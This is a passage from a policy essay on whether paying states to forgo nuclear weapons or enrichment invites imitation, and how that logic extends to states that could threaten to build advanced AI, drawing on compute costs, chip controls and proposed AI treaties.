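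The United States made concessions to South Korea in a joint statement on 14 November 2025 and to Saudi Arabia four days later, when Trump and Mohammed bin Salman announced the outline of their nuclear agreement. Neither state had time to learn from the other's success, and both had wanted enrichment for years. The simplest explanation is that a new administration was willing to trade permissions that its predecessors had refused. If so, who is in the White House should influence other states as much as what Saudi Arabia received.

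### Evidence that would separate a lesson from a threat

A precedent may have prompted each of the demands in the Gulf and East Asia, but each also has an ordinary explanation. The dates of the demands help distinguish between these explanations.

| Demand | When it appeared | Concession it might copy | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: freedom to enrich | 2015, if Royce is right | Iran deal, 2015 | Fear of Iran |
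| Saudi Arabia: freedom to enrich | Between 2008 and 2015 | Iran deal, 2015 | Fear of Iran; plans to make and export fuel |
| South Korea: nuclear consultation | By January 2023 | NATO's arrangements, 1960s | North Korea's arsenal |
| South Korea: enrichment and reprocessing | By the early 2010s | Japan's consent, 1988 | Reliance on imported fuel; North Korea |
| South Korea: nuclear-powered submarines | By 2017 | Australia's submarines, 2021 | North Korean and Chinese submarines |
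| Japan: nuclear-powered submarines | By 20 October 2025 | Approval for South Korea, 30 October 2025 | China's navy |

In both submarine cases, the demand came before the concession, so it cannot have started as a copy of it. The concession may still have strengthened the demand or led the government to make it openly. The UAE's complaint is the clearest response to a precedent, and South Korea's resentment of Japan's rights is the next clearest.

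Another test is whether a state's demands fade when its neighbour's treatment gets worse. The United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018 and struck Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. If Saudi Arabia had mainly been copying Iran's success, its interest in enrichment should have faded, but it did not. However, Iran expanded its enrichment after 2018, so fear of Iran would have sustained the Saudi demand. By 2026 Iran's plants were badly damaged, but its politicians were discussing withdrawal from the NPT, so it is hard to say whether Saudi Arabia had more or less to fear.

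Records of private discussions would be better evidence than speeches, because diplomats have reason to cite a rival's better terms in public even if those terms are not their real motive. Cabinet papers showing that ministers raised their demands after studying another state's deal would support the objection. Requests for Saudi terms from countries with no dangerous neighbour, perhaps in Latin America or Southeast Asia, would also support it, because they would be hard to explain by fear.

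The UAE may soon provide a more direct test. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE will gain a right to ask for better terms, while the threat from Iran will be much the same immediately before and after. An Emirati request soon afterwards would therefore be a response to what Saudi Arabia received. It would show that the concession had weakened the UAE's earlier promise not to enrich uranium, but not that the UAE wanted a bomb.

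## Terms of payment that limit imitation

If the UAE asks for the Saudi terms, Washington will have to respond to a demand prompted by its own concession. A payer that expects such demands can try to limit them when it designs the first deal. By the earlier inequality, it can make threats less rewarding or more burdensome. Nearly every method has a drawback, usually because it also affects states that really want a bomb.

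### The same payment for every state that abstains

One approach is to pay all states that abstain, whether or not they have threatened to build. Imitators threaten in order to receive a larger payment. If quiet and threatening states both receive 4, a threat adds nothing, so even one made in a minister's speech is not worth the small effort and risk.

Under Article IV of the NPT, every member that keeps its promise not to build weapons has a right to civil nuclear energy "without discrimination." The reactors that Washington promised North Korea caused resentment partly because they went beyond this general offer.

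A generous payment to everyone would be very expensive. Spaniel estimates that at least 36 states could build nuclear weapons but have not. Paying 4 to each of 36 states would cost 144, nearly five times the harm from a new weapon in the earlier example (30). Paying each state 0.5 would cost only 18, but it would not satisfy a state that will build unless it gets 4. The payer would have to offer that state more, and other states could again hope for the same.

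The benefit in Article IV may also help states build a bomb. A power programme produces plutonium and gives engineers relevant experience. Several statistical studies have found that states with more civil nuclear cooperation agreements, or more technical aid on the fuel cycle, were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The political scientist Nicholas Miller discusses these studies in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), but argues that power programmes also create political obstacles to a bomb. Inspectors and intelligence agencies watch the programmes closely, and sanctions can cut off the fuel and parts they need.

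Miller counts 28 countries that had or were building power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had begun a power programme first, and only Argentina had a reactor running. His year-by-year comparison of countries from 1954 to 2000 found that those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme. So few countries started one that the test could miss a moderate effect, but the result counts against the idea that reactors commonly lead to bombs.

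Miller's results are less reassuring about threats to build. He points out that a state which wants a bomb and hopes to avoid foreign pressure is probably better off working in secret, without a power programme. But a state that threatens to build in order to be paid has to attract notice, so the scrutiny that discourages a real builder may suit it. Reactors alone give a state little to bargain with, which limits the danger. In the 1970s the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping planned exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them. A general payment in reactors and fuel, without enrichment or reprocessing technology, should create few new threats that a payer would believe.

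### A class that no new state can join

Another way to limit the bill is to pay only states that met a condition in the past. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In the Trilateral Statement of 14 January 1994, the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus would receive compensation for the highly enriched uranium in those warheads. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to supply Ukraine's power stations with fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help it provide the fuel. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

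Only states that had inherited Soviet warheads could qualify for this payment, so no other government could obtain it by starting a weapons programme. The number of warheads also limited the total payment. The terms did not penalise Belarus, the most cooperative of the three states. It had joined the NPT in July 1993, before the compensation was settled, and the statement still covered it.

States in the closed class could still bargain hard. When Ukraine's parliament approved the START arms reduction treaty in November 1993, it attached a long list of conditions, including compensation. States outside the class could have concluded that holding out benefits a state with warheads, but they would have needed to acquire warheads before they could do the same.

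There is rarely such a clear boundary already in place, but a payer can create one by announcing a cut-off date, much as the carbon scheme for developing countries excluded production lines that factories added later. This limits imitation only if other states believe that the payer will never move the date. India's 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules gives them some reason to doubt it, since India first tested a nuclear device after the NPT's own cut-off.

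### Promising the first state equal terms

An equal-terms clause, like the one in the UAE's agreement, removes a reason for the first state to delay signing. A government that expects its neighbour to hold out for more may otherwise hold out too, but a strong clause lets it sign now and receive any better terms the neighbour gets later.

The clause limits the payer's freedom to make concessions, but this can help it in later talks. In the earlier example, a payer had paid three states 1 each, and a fourth asked for 4 in return for restraint that was worth 10 to the payer. Without the clause, the payer could gain from any deal below 10. If it must raise the first three payments to match the fourth, a payment of T costs it T + 3(T − 1), which exceeds 10 once T is above 3.25. The payer can therefore truthfully say that agreeing to 4 would cost it more than the restraint is worth. Economists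 have made the same point about sellers who promise each customer the lowest price they give anyone, which makes discounts expensive and leads the sellers to resist them.

If the fourth state is bluffing and would settle for 1, the clause saves the payer money. If it really needs 4, there is no deal, and the payer misses the gain of 6 it could have made without the clause. Like most commitments to be tough, the clause helps the payer only if the payer has judged the other side correctly.

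The clause has to be strong to have either effect. The UAE's clause did not deter Washington from offering Saudi Arabia a route to enrichment, perhaps because its remedy is weak.

### Paying before there is a plant

A payer can also make its offer before a state has built anything to bargain with. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) proposes that the United States "buy out" its allies' nuclear ambitions before they have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Volpe thinks that denying them the technology has become harder, because France, Russia and eventually China will offer fuel-cycle services on easier terms, and that sanctions against allies do too much damage to be attractive. The United States would instead offer political, economic and military assistance in return for a promise not to acquire the plants. He expects this to fail with mature programmes such as those of Japan and South Korea,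 but thinks it is promising for newcomers such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

Early payment should be cheaper because a newcomer has less to give up. At a payment of 4 in the earlier example, the payer could afford seven claimants for each one that would really have built. At a payment of 1, it could afford 29. But there will be more claimants, since a newcomer can qualify by announcing plans, without spending years on a plant. The cost of making a believable claim falls towards the cost of feigning interest, and the payer knows less about each claimant because there is less to inspect.

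Volpe acknowledges a "high risk of moral hazard" as one of the practical problems with his proposal. Another is that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, who see enrichment as part of their rights under Article IV, would object to legally binding promises. He wants American negotiators to be free to seek the strictest limits each country will accept, and he suggests offering help with civil nuclear power in return, notably with managing spent fuel.

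Paying a country by taking away its spent fuel does more to limit imitation than making the terms flexible. Only a country that runs reactors has spent fuel to dispose of, so a government with no serious plans for nuclear power would gain nothing by pretending to want an enrichment plant. Flexible terms may encourage imitation, because each country can ask for what a more stubborn neighbour got. On balance, Volpe's scheme would attract fewer pretenders than an offer of cash, but a state that is about to buy reactors anyway could still announce an interest in enrichment to get its waste taken away.

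Washington has also had limited success in persuading countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE and Taiwan did so in their agreements with the United States, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary examines American efforts in the 1970s over Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and concludes that optimism about Washington's ability to dissuade countries is "misplaced". Saudi Arabia, one of Volpe's better prospects, did not give up enrichment and obtained a possible route to it in 2026. Access to American reactors may simply have been too small an inducement, since Volpe had larger packages in mind.

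### Payments that can stop

Reardon advises a payer to make its inducements reversible whenever the other side could easily go back on its promise. Oil is easy to withhold, as KEDO showed in December 2002. A payer cannot take back a finished reactor, but the reactor needs fuel. According to Miller, only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, in 2017, while 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes. All but one of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

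Instalments work best against a state that plans to take the money and then build. They work less well against a pretender, which never wanted a bomb and can collect for as long as the payments last. The pretender does risk the payer stopping for reasons of its own. Suppose the payment of 4 comes in ten yearly instalments of 0.4, and each year after the first there is a one in ten chance that a new government cancels the rest. The expected total is then about 2.6. In the earlier illustration, a real programme costs 3, including the expected loss from punishment, so no state would start one just for this money, even if the first instalment were certain. Feigning interest costs only 0.3 and is still worthwhile.

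Sincere states would discount the payments in the same way, so the payer would have to raise each instalment to about 0.61 to give a state an expected total of 4. Reardon blames the collapse of the Agreed Framework largely on political change in Washington, which made it hard for the United States to deliver what it had promised. He recommends inducements that benefit powerful groups in the payer's own country, such as exporters, because they will defend the deal. That is sensible, but exporters with contracts may defend the deal just as fiercely after the other side has cheated, so the payer becomes more reliable partly by losing the ability to withdraw.

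Inducements also have no effect on a state that expects to keep them whatever it does. Miller's later book on American nonproliferation policy argues that inducements are less effective than sanctions. Andrew Coe disagrees in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book. He thinks American inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to get them even if they continued to pursue weapons.

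### Penalties for starting a programme

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions have done little to halt weapons programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting them. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible. Governments that relied on the United States for trade and security then had much to lose by starting a programme, and they stopped doing so. Only isolated regimes still tried, and sanctions gave Washington little leverage over them. This explains why the sanctions Washington imposed so often failed even though, on Miller's account, the threat of them was working.

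Nicholas Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions episodes, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of his work, *Nicholas Miller*. He reports in his later book that sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases.

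Saunders and colleagues point out that part of the decline may be due to the NPT, which came into force in 1970, or to the export controls that the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate in the mid-1970s. Miller accounts statistically for whether each state had joined the treaty, but Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, notes that the treaty may have changed the behaviour even of states outside it.

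If Miller is right, penalties should discourage imitation most among states that depend on the payer. Suppose sanctions would cost 20 for a state with close ties to the United States and 2 for an isolated state, and the chance of punishment for a real programme is still one in five. For the first state, the programme's total expected cost is 5, so it would lose by building even if it were certain to receive the payment of 4. For the isolated state, the total is 1.4, so it needs only a 35 per cent chance of payment to break even. A third state that resembles North Korea would therefore be much harder to deter than one that resembles South Korea.

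A payer could pay states that already have programmes and punish any state that starts one later. A statistical study that the Rising Powers Initiative summarises gives this idea some support. It finds that the nonproliferation regime discourages states from starting programmes but makes states that already have them less likely to give them up. One would expect this if only determined governments defy the penalties, and paying those governments may be the best remaining way to change their minds.

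A policy of sanctioning new states instead of paying them is hard to maintain once a state has defied it. Sanctions will probably not stop the programme, so the payer has the same reason to pay the newcomer as it had to pay the others. Other states can foresee this, which makes the threat of sanctions less credible. Laws that require sanctions make it more credible, but governments find ways around them. The United States gave nonproliferation in Pakistan a low priority after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help.

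Penalties for weapons programmes also give the payer little leverage over an ally that builds an enrichment plant under inspection, or only talks about building one. They therefore work better against real weapons programmes than against feigned interest or demands for equal terms.

### Protection instead of money

Money is useful to every government, but protection is worth most to those with a dangerous enemy. Bell et al. (2023) include alliances, arms transfers and the deployment of American forces among the tools the United States has used to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Suppose a defence commitment is worth 4 to a state with a hostile neighbour but only 0.2 to a state without one. The second state would not feign interest in a bomb to get the commitment, because it would lose 0.3 by pretending.

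Some forms of payment are valuable mainly to states that face a threat. One example is the Nuclear Consultative Group, which South Korea obtained in 2023. Its regular talks about deterring North Korea are valuable to South Korea but would be of almost no use to Argentina or Brazil, even if either could easily enrich uranium. A threatened state that doesn't want a bomb can still exaggerate its interest to get more protection. But threatened states are also among the most likely to build, so a payer wastes less by offering them protection than by offering cash to everyone.

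Protection may end up demanding more of the United States than any other inducement. Promising to defend an ally requires little at first, but keeping the promise could mean fighting a nuclear-armed enemy. Protection is also hard to offer an adversary. North Korea could value the security assurances the United States promised it in 1994 only as far as it trusted the United States.

### When restraint goes unrewarded

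Third states can also learn from a payer that gives too little. In March 2007 Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, told the BBC that his country had not been properly compensated for giving up its nuclear programme, and that Iran and North Korea would therefore not follow its example. He had an interest in saying so because he wanted more, and by then the United States had lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations. But Libya also acted on the complaint. In November 2009 it held up the removal of its last highly enriched uranium for about a month, and Qaddafi's son told the American ambassador that Libya was fed up with the slow progress in relations, according to an embassy cable published by WikiLeaks.

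The NATO air campaign that helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011 did far more to discourage disarmament than a disappointing reward. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American research institute CNAS, lists it among several cases in which Washington punished states that had limited their programmes. Washington also kept sanctions on Iraq after it had dismantled its programmes, and reimposed them on Iran while it was complying with its deal. Russia set a similar example when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, after promising in December 1994 to respect the country's borders.

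Miller warns that a threat of sanctions deters a state only if it expects to escape them by abstaining. In the illustration, a real programme carries a one in five chance of a punishment that means a loss of 10. If an abstaining state also faces a one in ten chance of the same punishment, starting a programme adds only 1 to its expected loss instead of 2. The chance of payment needed to justify a real programme then falls from 75 per cent to 50. Breaking promises to states that disarm can therefore encourage the imitation that critics of payment fear.

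To make American promises more reliable, Miller recommends giving Congress a chance to vote against a deal at the start, providing sanctions relief promptly, and not withholding it over unrelated disputes. Each change would raise the expected value of a deal for pretenders as well as sincere states. But refusing to pay in full is a poor way to discourage pretenders. If states believe the payer has a 60 per cent chance of delivering, a state that would give up a bomb for a guaranteed 4 will ask for nearly 7. A pretender would have abstained for nothing, so it can accept an unreliable offer that a sincere state would reject. A payer that wants fewer pretenders would do better to narrow which states qualify and pay those states in full.

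## Which states could make a believable threat to build advanced AI

To limit which states qualify for payment, a payer has to know which ones could build what it fears. This is harder to judge for advanced AI than for nuclear weapons, because any given level of AI capability quickly becomes cheaper to reach, while leading the field keeps getting more expensive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives several reasons why a government might want others to hold back. AI could give a rival military dominance, help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids, or escape human control. No government is known to have paid another to stay out of advanced AI, so any account of how states would bargain over it is an inference from the nuclear record. The earlier inequality, which weighs the expected payment against the cost and risk of a threat, still applies,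 but the values are very different for AI.

### What a leading system costs

Developers train an AI model by running huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which put the most expensive training run by July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the cheapest way to openly build one nuclear bomb a year would cost about $200 million in 1993 prices.

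The final training run accounts for a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. Spending has grown since. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

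A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Few sites are that large. The largest in operation in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) treat a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing and put its price at $3 billion to $5 billion.

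A state that is content to follow can spend much less. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research compute over a year in 2024–25. Denain and Wu suggest that followers may save money by learning from the leaders which ideas work, though their evidence on this is inconclusive. MiniMax may also have had help from Claude, since Anthropic accuses it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

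### Who has the chips and the developers

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, and everyone else, including other American companies, owned the rest. These estimates, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leave out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

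Several other countries have their own AI developers. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) lists companies in France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the larger national programmes.

| State | Developers and plans | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| France and the EU | Mistral; four or five EU sites with about 100,000 chips each | Chips |
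| UAE | Falcon models; a five-gigawatt campus | American chips, on American export terms |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed company aiming for 2,200 megawatts | American technology, on American terms |
| Japan | Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, Rakuten | Parts from global supply chains |
| South Korea | Naver | Processors designed abroad |
| India | Sarvam | Foreign capital and chips |

None of these states is at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China, and conclude that no other state is credibly on the way to building frontier models independently. CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* rates Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, as mid-tier at best. Sakana AI claims that one of its products matches Anthropic's Mythos, but the product combines American companies' models and would presumably fail if those companies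 withdrew access.

Money is not the main obstacle for the richest of these states. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, enough to build almost four one-gigawatt data centres. South Korea's advantage is that its companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and Epoch AI puts memory at 63 per cent of the chips' component costs. Washington would therefore find it awkward to deny South Korea finished chips.

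### Why more states may qualify

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, but nobody knows by how much. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only the first stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian institute that studies how governments could restrain AI, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly reduction using models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates a reduction of several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

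If a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls sixfold a year, it will cost about $28 million in two years ($1 billion divided by 36), though this figure depends heavily on the rate of decline.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $28 million |
| 16-fold | $63 million | $3.9 million |
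| 60-fold | $17 million | $0.28 million |

Many governments could afford $28 million. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model, well short of the frontier, for $8 million to $14 million with recent chips. If the sixfold rate holds, a capability that only a few companies can afford now would soon cost two or three times as much as that model.

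The calculation probably overstates how quickly the number of capable states will grow. It covers only computing, and Epoch AI attributes 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff, whose pay isn't falling at the same rate. If $400 million of a $1 billion programme goes on staff and only the rest falls sixfold a year, the programme still costs about $417 million after two years. A state following the leaders may need fewer researchers, but it has to hire them away from companies that pay very well. Small programmes may also benefit less from better methods. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, finds that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more when more computing is used.

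A state can avoid training costs by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone with suitable chips can run and modify it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a very large one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, in which Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so those models would have been less useful to an ordinary customer attempting an attack. Open-weight models still lag at cyberattacks, but any state with enough chips can now run one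 that comes fairly close to the leading models.

Open weights also reduce what a payer gets for its money, because one state's promise not to train a model with the capability the payer fears is worth very little once anyone can download one. If this is right, the number of states that could demand payment will peak shortly before the payer loses interest in paying any of them. Nuclear weapons are different because a state with a published bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

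### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

These falling costs apply to a threat to reach a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen, but not to a threat to overtake the leaders, who use the same efficiencies to build something better. The cost of the largest training run has risen tenfold since GPT-4, which is roughly a doubling every year. At that rate, a leading run that costs $1 billion today will cost $4 billion in two years, while reproducing the capability it produces today will cost $28 million, less than a hundredth as much.

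Woodward and Rogoyski observe that a determined state can always build last year's model. Whether anyone would pay to prevent this depends on whether that model is dangerous. A payer that mainly fears losing its lead has little reason to pay anyone except the other leading power, but one that fears a particular capability in anyone's hands has to worry about more states every year.

An agreement between the leaders to pause would change this, because their capability would become a fixed target. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that stops and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but two years later it needs only about six, because chips keep accumulating. Gan took several of the inputs from a scenario and does not present them as measurements, and the model includes only two countries. Extending the result to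 third states is a further inference, but the same reasoning suggests that they would also come within reach of the leaders' capability. A pause could therefore give more states a believable threat to break it.

### Data centres that pay for themselves

Few countries could justify a civil enrichment plant commercially, but a data centre can earn money by running hospital software, translation services or banks' fraud checks. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the gradual replacement of its equipment. If renting out the chips brought in 90 per cent of that, the state would pay only $0.85 billion a year for the capacity to make a threat. If the site made a profit, the capacity would cost the state nothing. But AI chips age quickly, and if they lasted only three years, the annual cost would be about $13 billion, so a state with few customers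 could lose a great deal.

This makes a believable threat much less expensive than in the nuclear case, but it also weakens the claim that payment causes states to build. A government that expects to profit from a data centre will build it whether or not anyone might pay it to stop. The prospect of payment would then lead mostly to more demands and threats, and to few additional data centres. A payer could hardly ask the state to close the data centre, as it might with an enrichment plant, so it would have to pay for a promise about how the state uses the chips.

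### Ambition is easy to announce and hard to check

Many governments now say they want "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under national control. CNAS (2026) counts 11 such projects in India, more than in any other country, and reports that Ghana and South Africa have started the first computing projects in its index from Sub-Saharan Africa. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, however, describes a significant gap between ambitious national strategies and what states can operate.

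Announcements are therefore poor evidence that a state could build anything dangerous, and a payer can usually ignore them. Some do reflect a real interest in building, though. CNAS attributes much of the enthusiasm to unease about American policy, since governments want some protection in case Washington restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage. Such states have their own reasons to build and don't expect to be paid to stop.

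A payer can at least see the largest AI facilities. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are running models for customers or training a new one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI, and lists among the standard objections to the comparison that AI is digital and hard to detect. The IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium because the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes. An equivalent limit for computing would need regular revision as training became more efficient.

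It is even harder to confirm that a state has given up a finished model. Inspectors could count Libya's centrifuges, and an aircraft could carry them out of the country. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that states may never be able to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. A state could in principle accept payment to delete a model, keep a copy, and later demand payment again. If payers understand this, they will pay little for a promise to destroy a model, and a state would do best to bargain when it has the chips but has not yet trained a dangerous model. This resembles Volpe's finding that states bargain best at an intermediate stage of nuclear progress, but no one has tested whether the same is true for AI.

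### Refusing the chips

Instead of paying a state not to train a dangerous model, the payer can often deny it the chips, an option the payer largely lacked in nuclear bargaining. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, as the physical input that governments can control. But many countries have uranium deposits, and North Korea could mine its own. Barnett notes that, by contrast, a few factories produce virtually all advanced AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the machines for printing circuits.

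The payer can punish a state in the same way. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in the CNAS index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Washington can also act quickly. On 12 June 2026, it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July. The order was not a punishment for any state, but it showed governments that relied on the models what a punishment would involve.

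Miller argues that sanctions deter states that depend on the payer. This should be even more true of advanced AI, because even an isolated state with little to lose from sanctions will struggle to get the chips.

Sabotage is another possible punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disrupt rivals' most threatening projects, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. They are mainly concerned with great powers seeking dominance. A smaller state's data centre would be easier to hit, but it may belong partly to American companies or serve American customers, which would make the United States reluctant to damage it.

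In the earlier illustration, a state needed a better than 75 per cent chance of receiving 4 before a real nuclear programme was worth starting. Suppose that civil income reduces the cost of an AI programme to 0.1, and that losing access to chips and models would be a loss of 5. With the same one in five chance of punishment, the programme's cost and the expected loss total 1.1, so the state needs only a 27.5 per cent chance of payment. But cutting off chips is far easier than bombing a reactor, so punishment may be more likely. If its chance rises to four in five, the total is 4.1, and the threat is not worth making even if payment is certain. These values are guesses, but they suggest that the payer's readiness to withhold chips matters more than the programme's cost.

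Withholding chips has drawbacks. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, as many as a frontier cluster contains, though the chips probably went to many buyers. Withholding them also gives other states a reason to develop their own supply. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

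Refusal also doesn't affect the chips a state already has, which become more useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, 100,000 chips will be able to do in two years what would take 3.6 million of the same chips today. For comparison, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million such chips at the end of 2025. A payer that sells chips to a friendly government may therefore later want to pay that government not to build advanced AI with them. In a few years, the most believable threats will probably come from states that are buying large numbers of chips now, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

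### Whether companies could make the same threat

A few companies are much closer to the frontier than any state in the table. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company could demand compensation for not building its next model, and the threat would be believable because it was going to build the model anyway. Paying it would be an exchange in Oye's sense, with the payment covering the profits it expected to lose.

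A government rarely needs to pay a company under its own laws not to build advanced AI, because it can order the company to stop. The company might do better to threaten to move abroad. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from American cloud companies, so they would have to leave most of it behind.

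## What AI agreements would offer, and who would claim it

A government can order its own companies to stop, but it has to persuade or coerce other governments. Researchers have proposed several agreements that would reward states for restraint in AI or penalise those that refuse. No published study appears to examine whether compensating one state would lead others to imitate it, so any prediction has to draw on both the terms of these proposals and the nuclear record.

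Some proposals would offer the same benefits to every state that follows the rules, which removes the reward for making threats. Others would base benefits partly on how much trouble a state could cause, so states would have a reason to buy chips or exaggerate their plans.

### Permission to own chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to use a monitored data centre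 for any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Normally, only members could buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe the freedom to make and own chips without a hostile response as a "positive incentive to join". They also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible benefits, and economic sanctions for states that still refuse to join. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a dangerous project, whether or not the state responsible had joined.

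Members can already buy most of what they would receive, so the offer is largely an exemption from a new penalty. A third state would gain nothing extra by threatening to train a forbidden model, and it would risk losing its chips. In the earlier inequality, the payment is close to zero and the expected punishment is high. The draft should therefore discourage states from starting projects, or pretending to, in order to be paid.

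However, a low limit on training makes it easier to threaten to break the agreement. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to complete a forbidden run. At the same rate, 1,600 would take about a week. Those chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. The resulting model would probably not be dangerous, since the draft sets the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods. But members could hardly ignore an open breach, so a state with a modest number of hidden chips would get attention it would not get today.

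The draft's Executive Council would also reward states that could cause trouble. The council would begin with the United States and China, and each member could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues expect it might admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but leave the choice to negotiation. A seat would be far more valuable than permission to buy chips. A government that expected such an agreement in a few years would have a reason to build large data centres first, to strengthen its negotiating position. The founders could reduce this incentive by fixing the list of members early, as the NPT did with its cut-off date. They would also have a reason to admit few others, because the council acts by consensus and every new member could block it.

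### Inspections, audits and other suppliers

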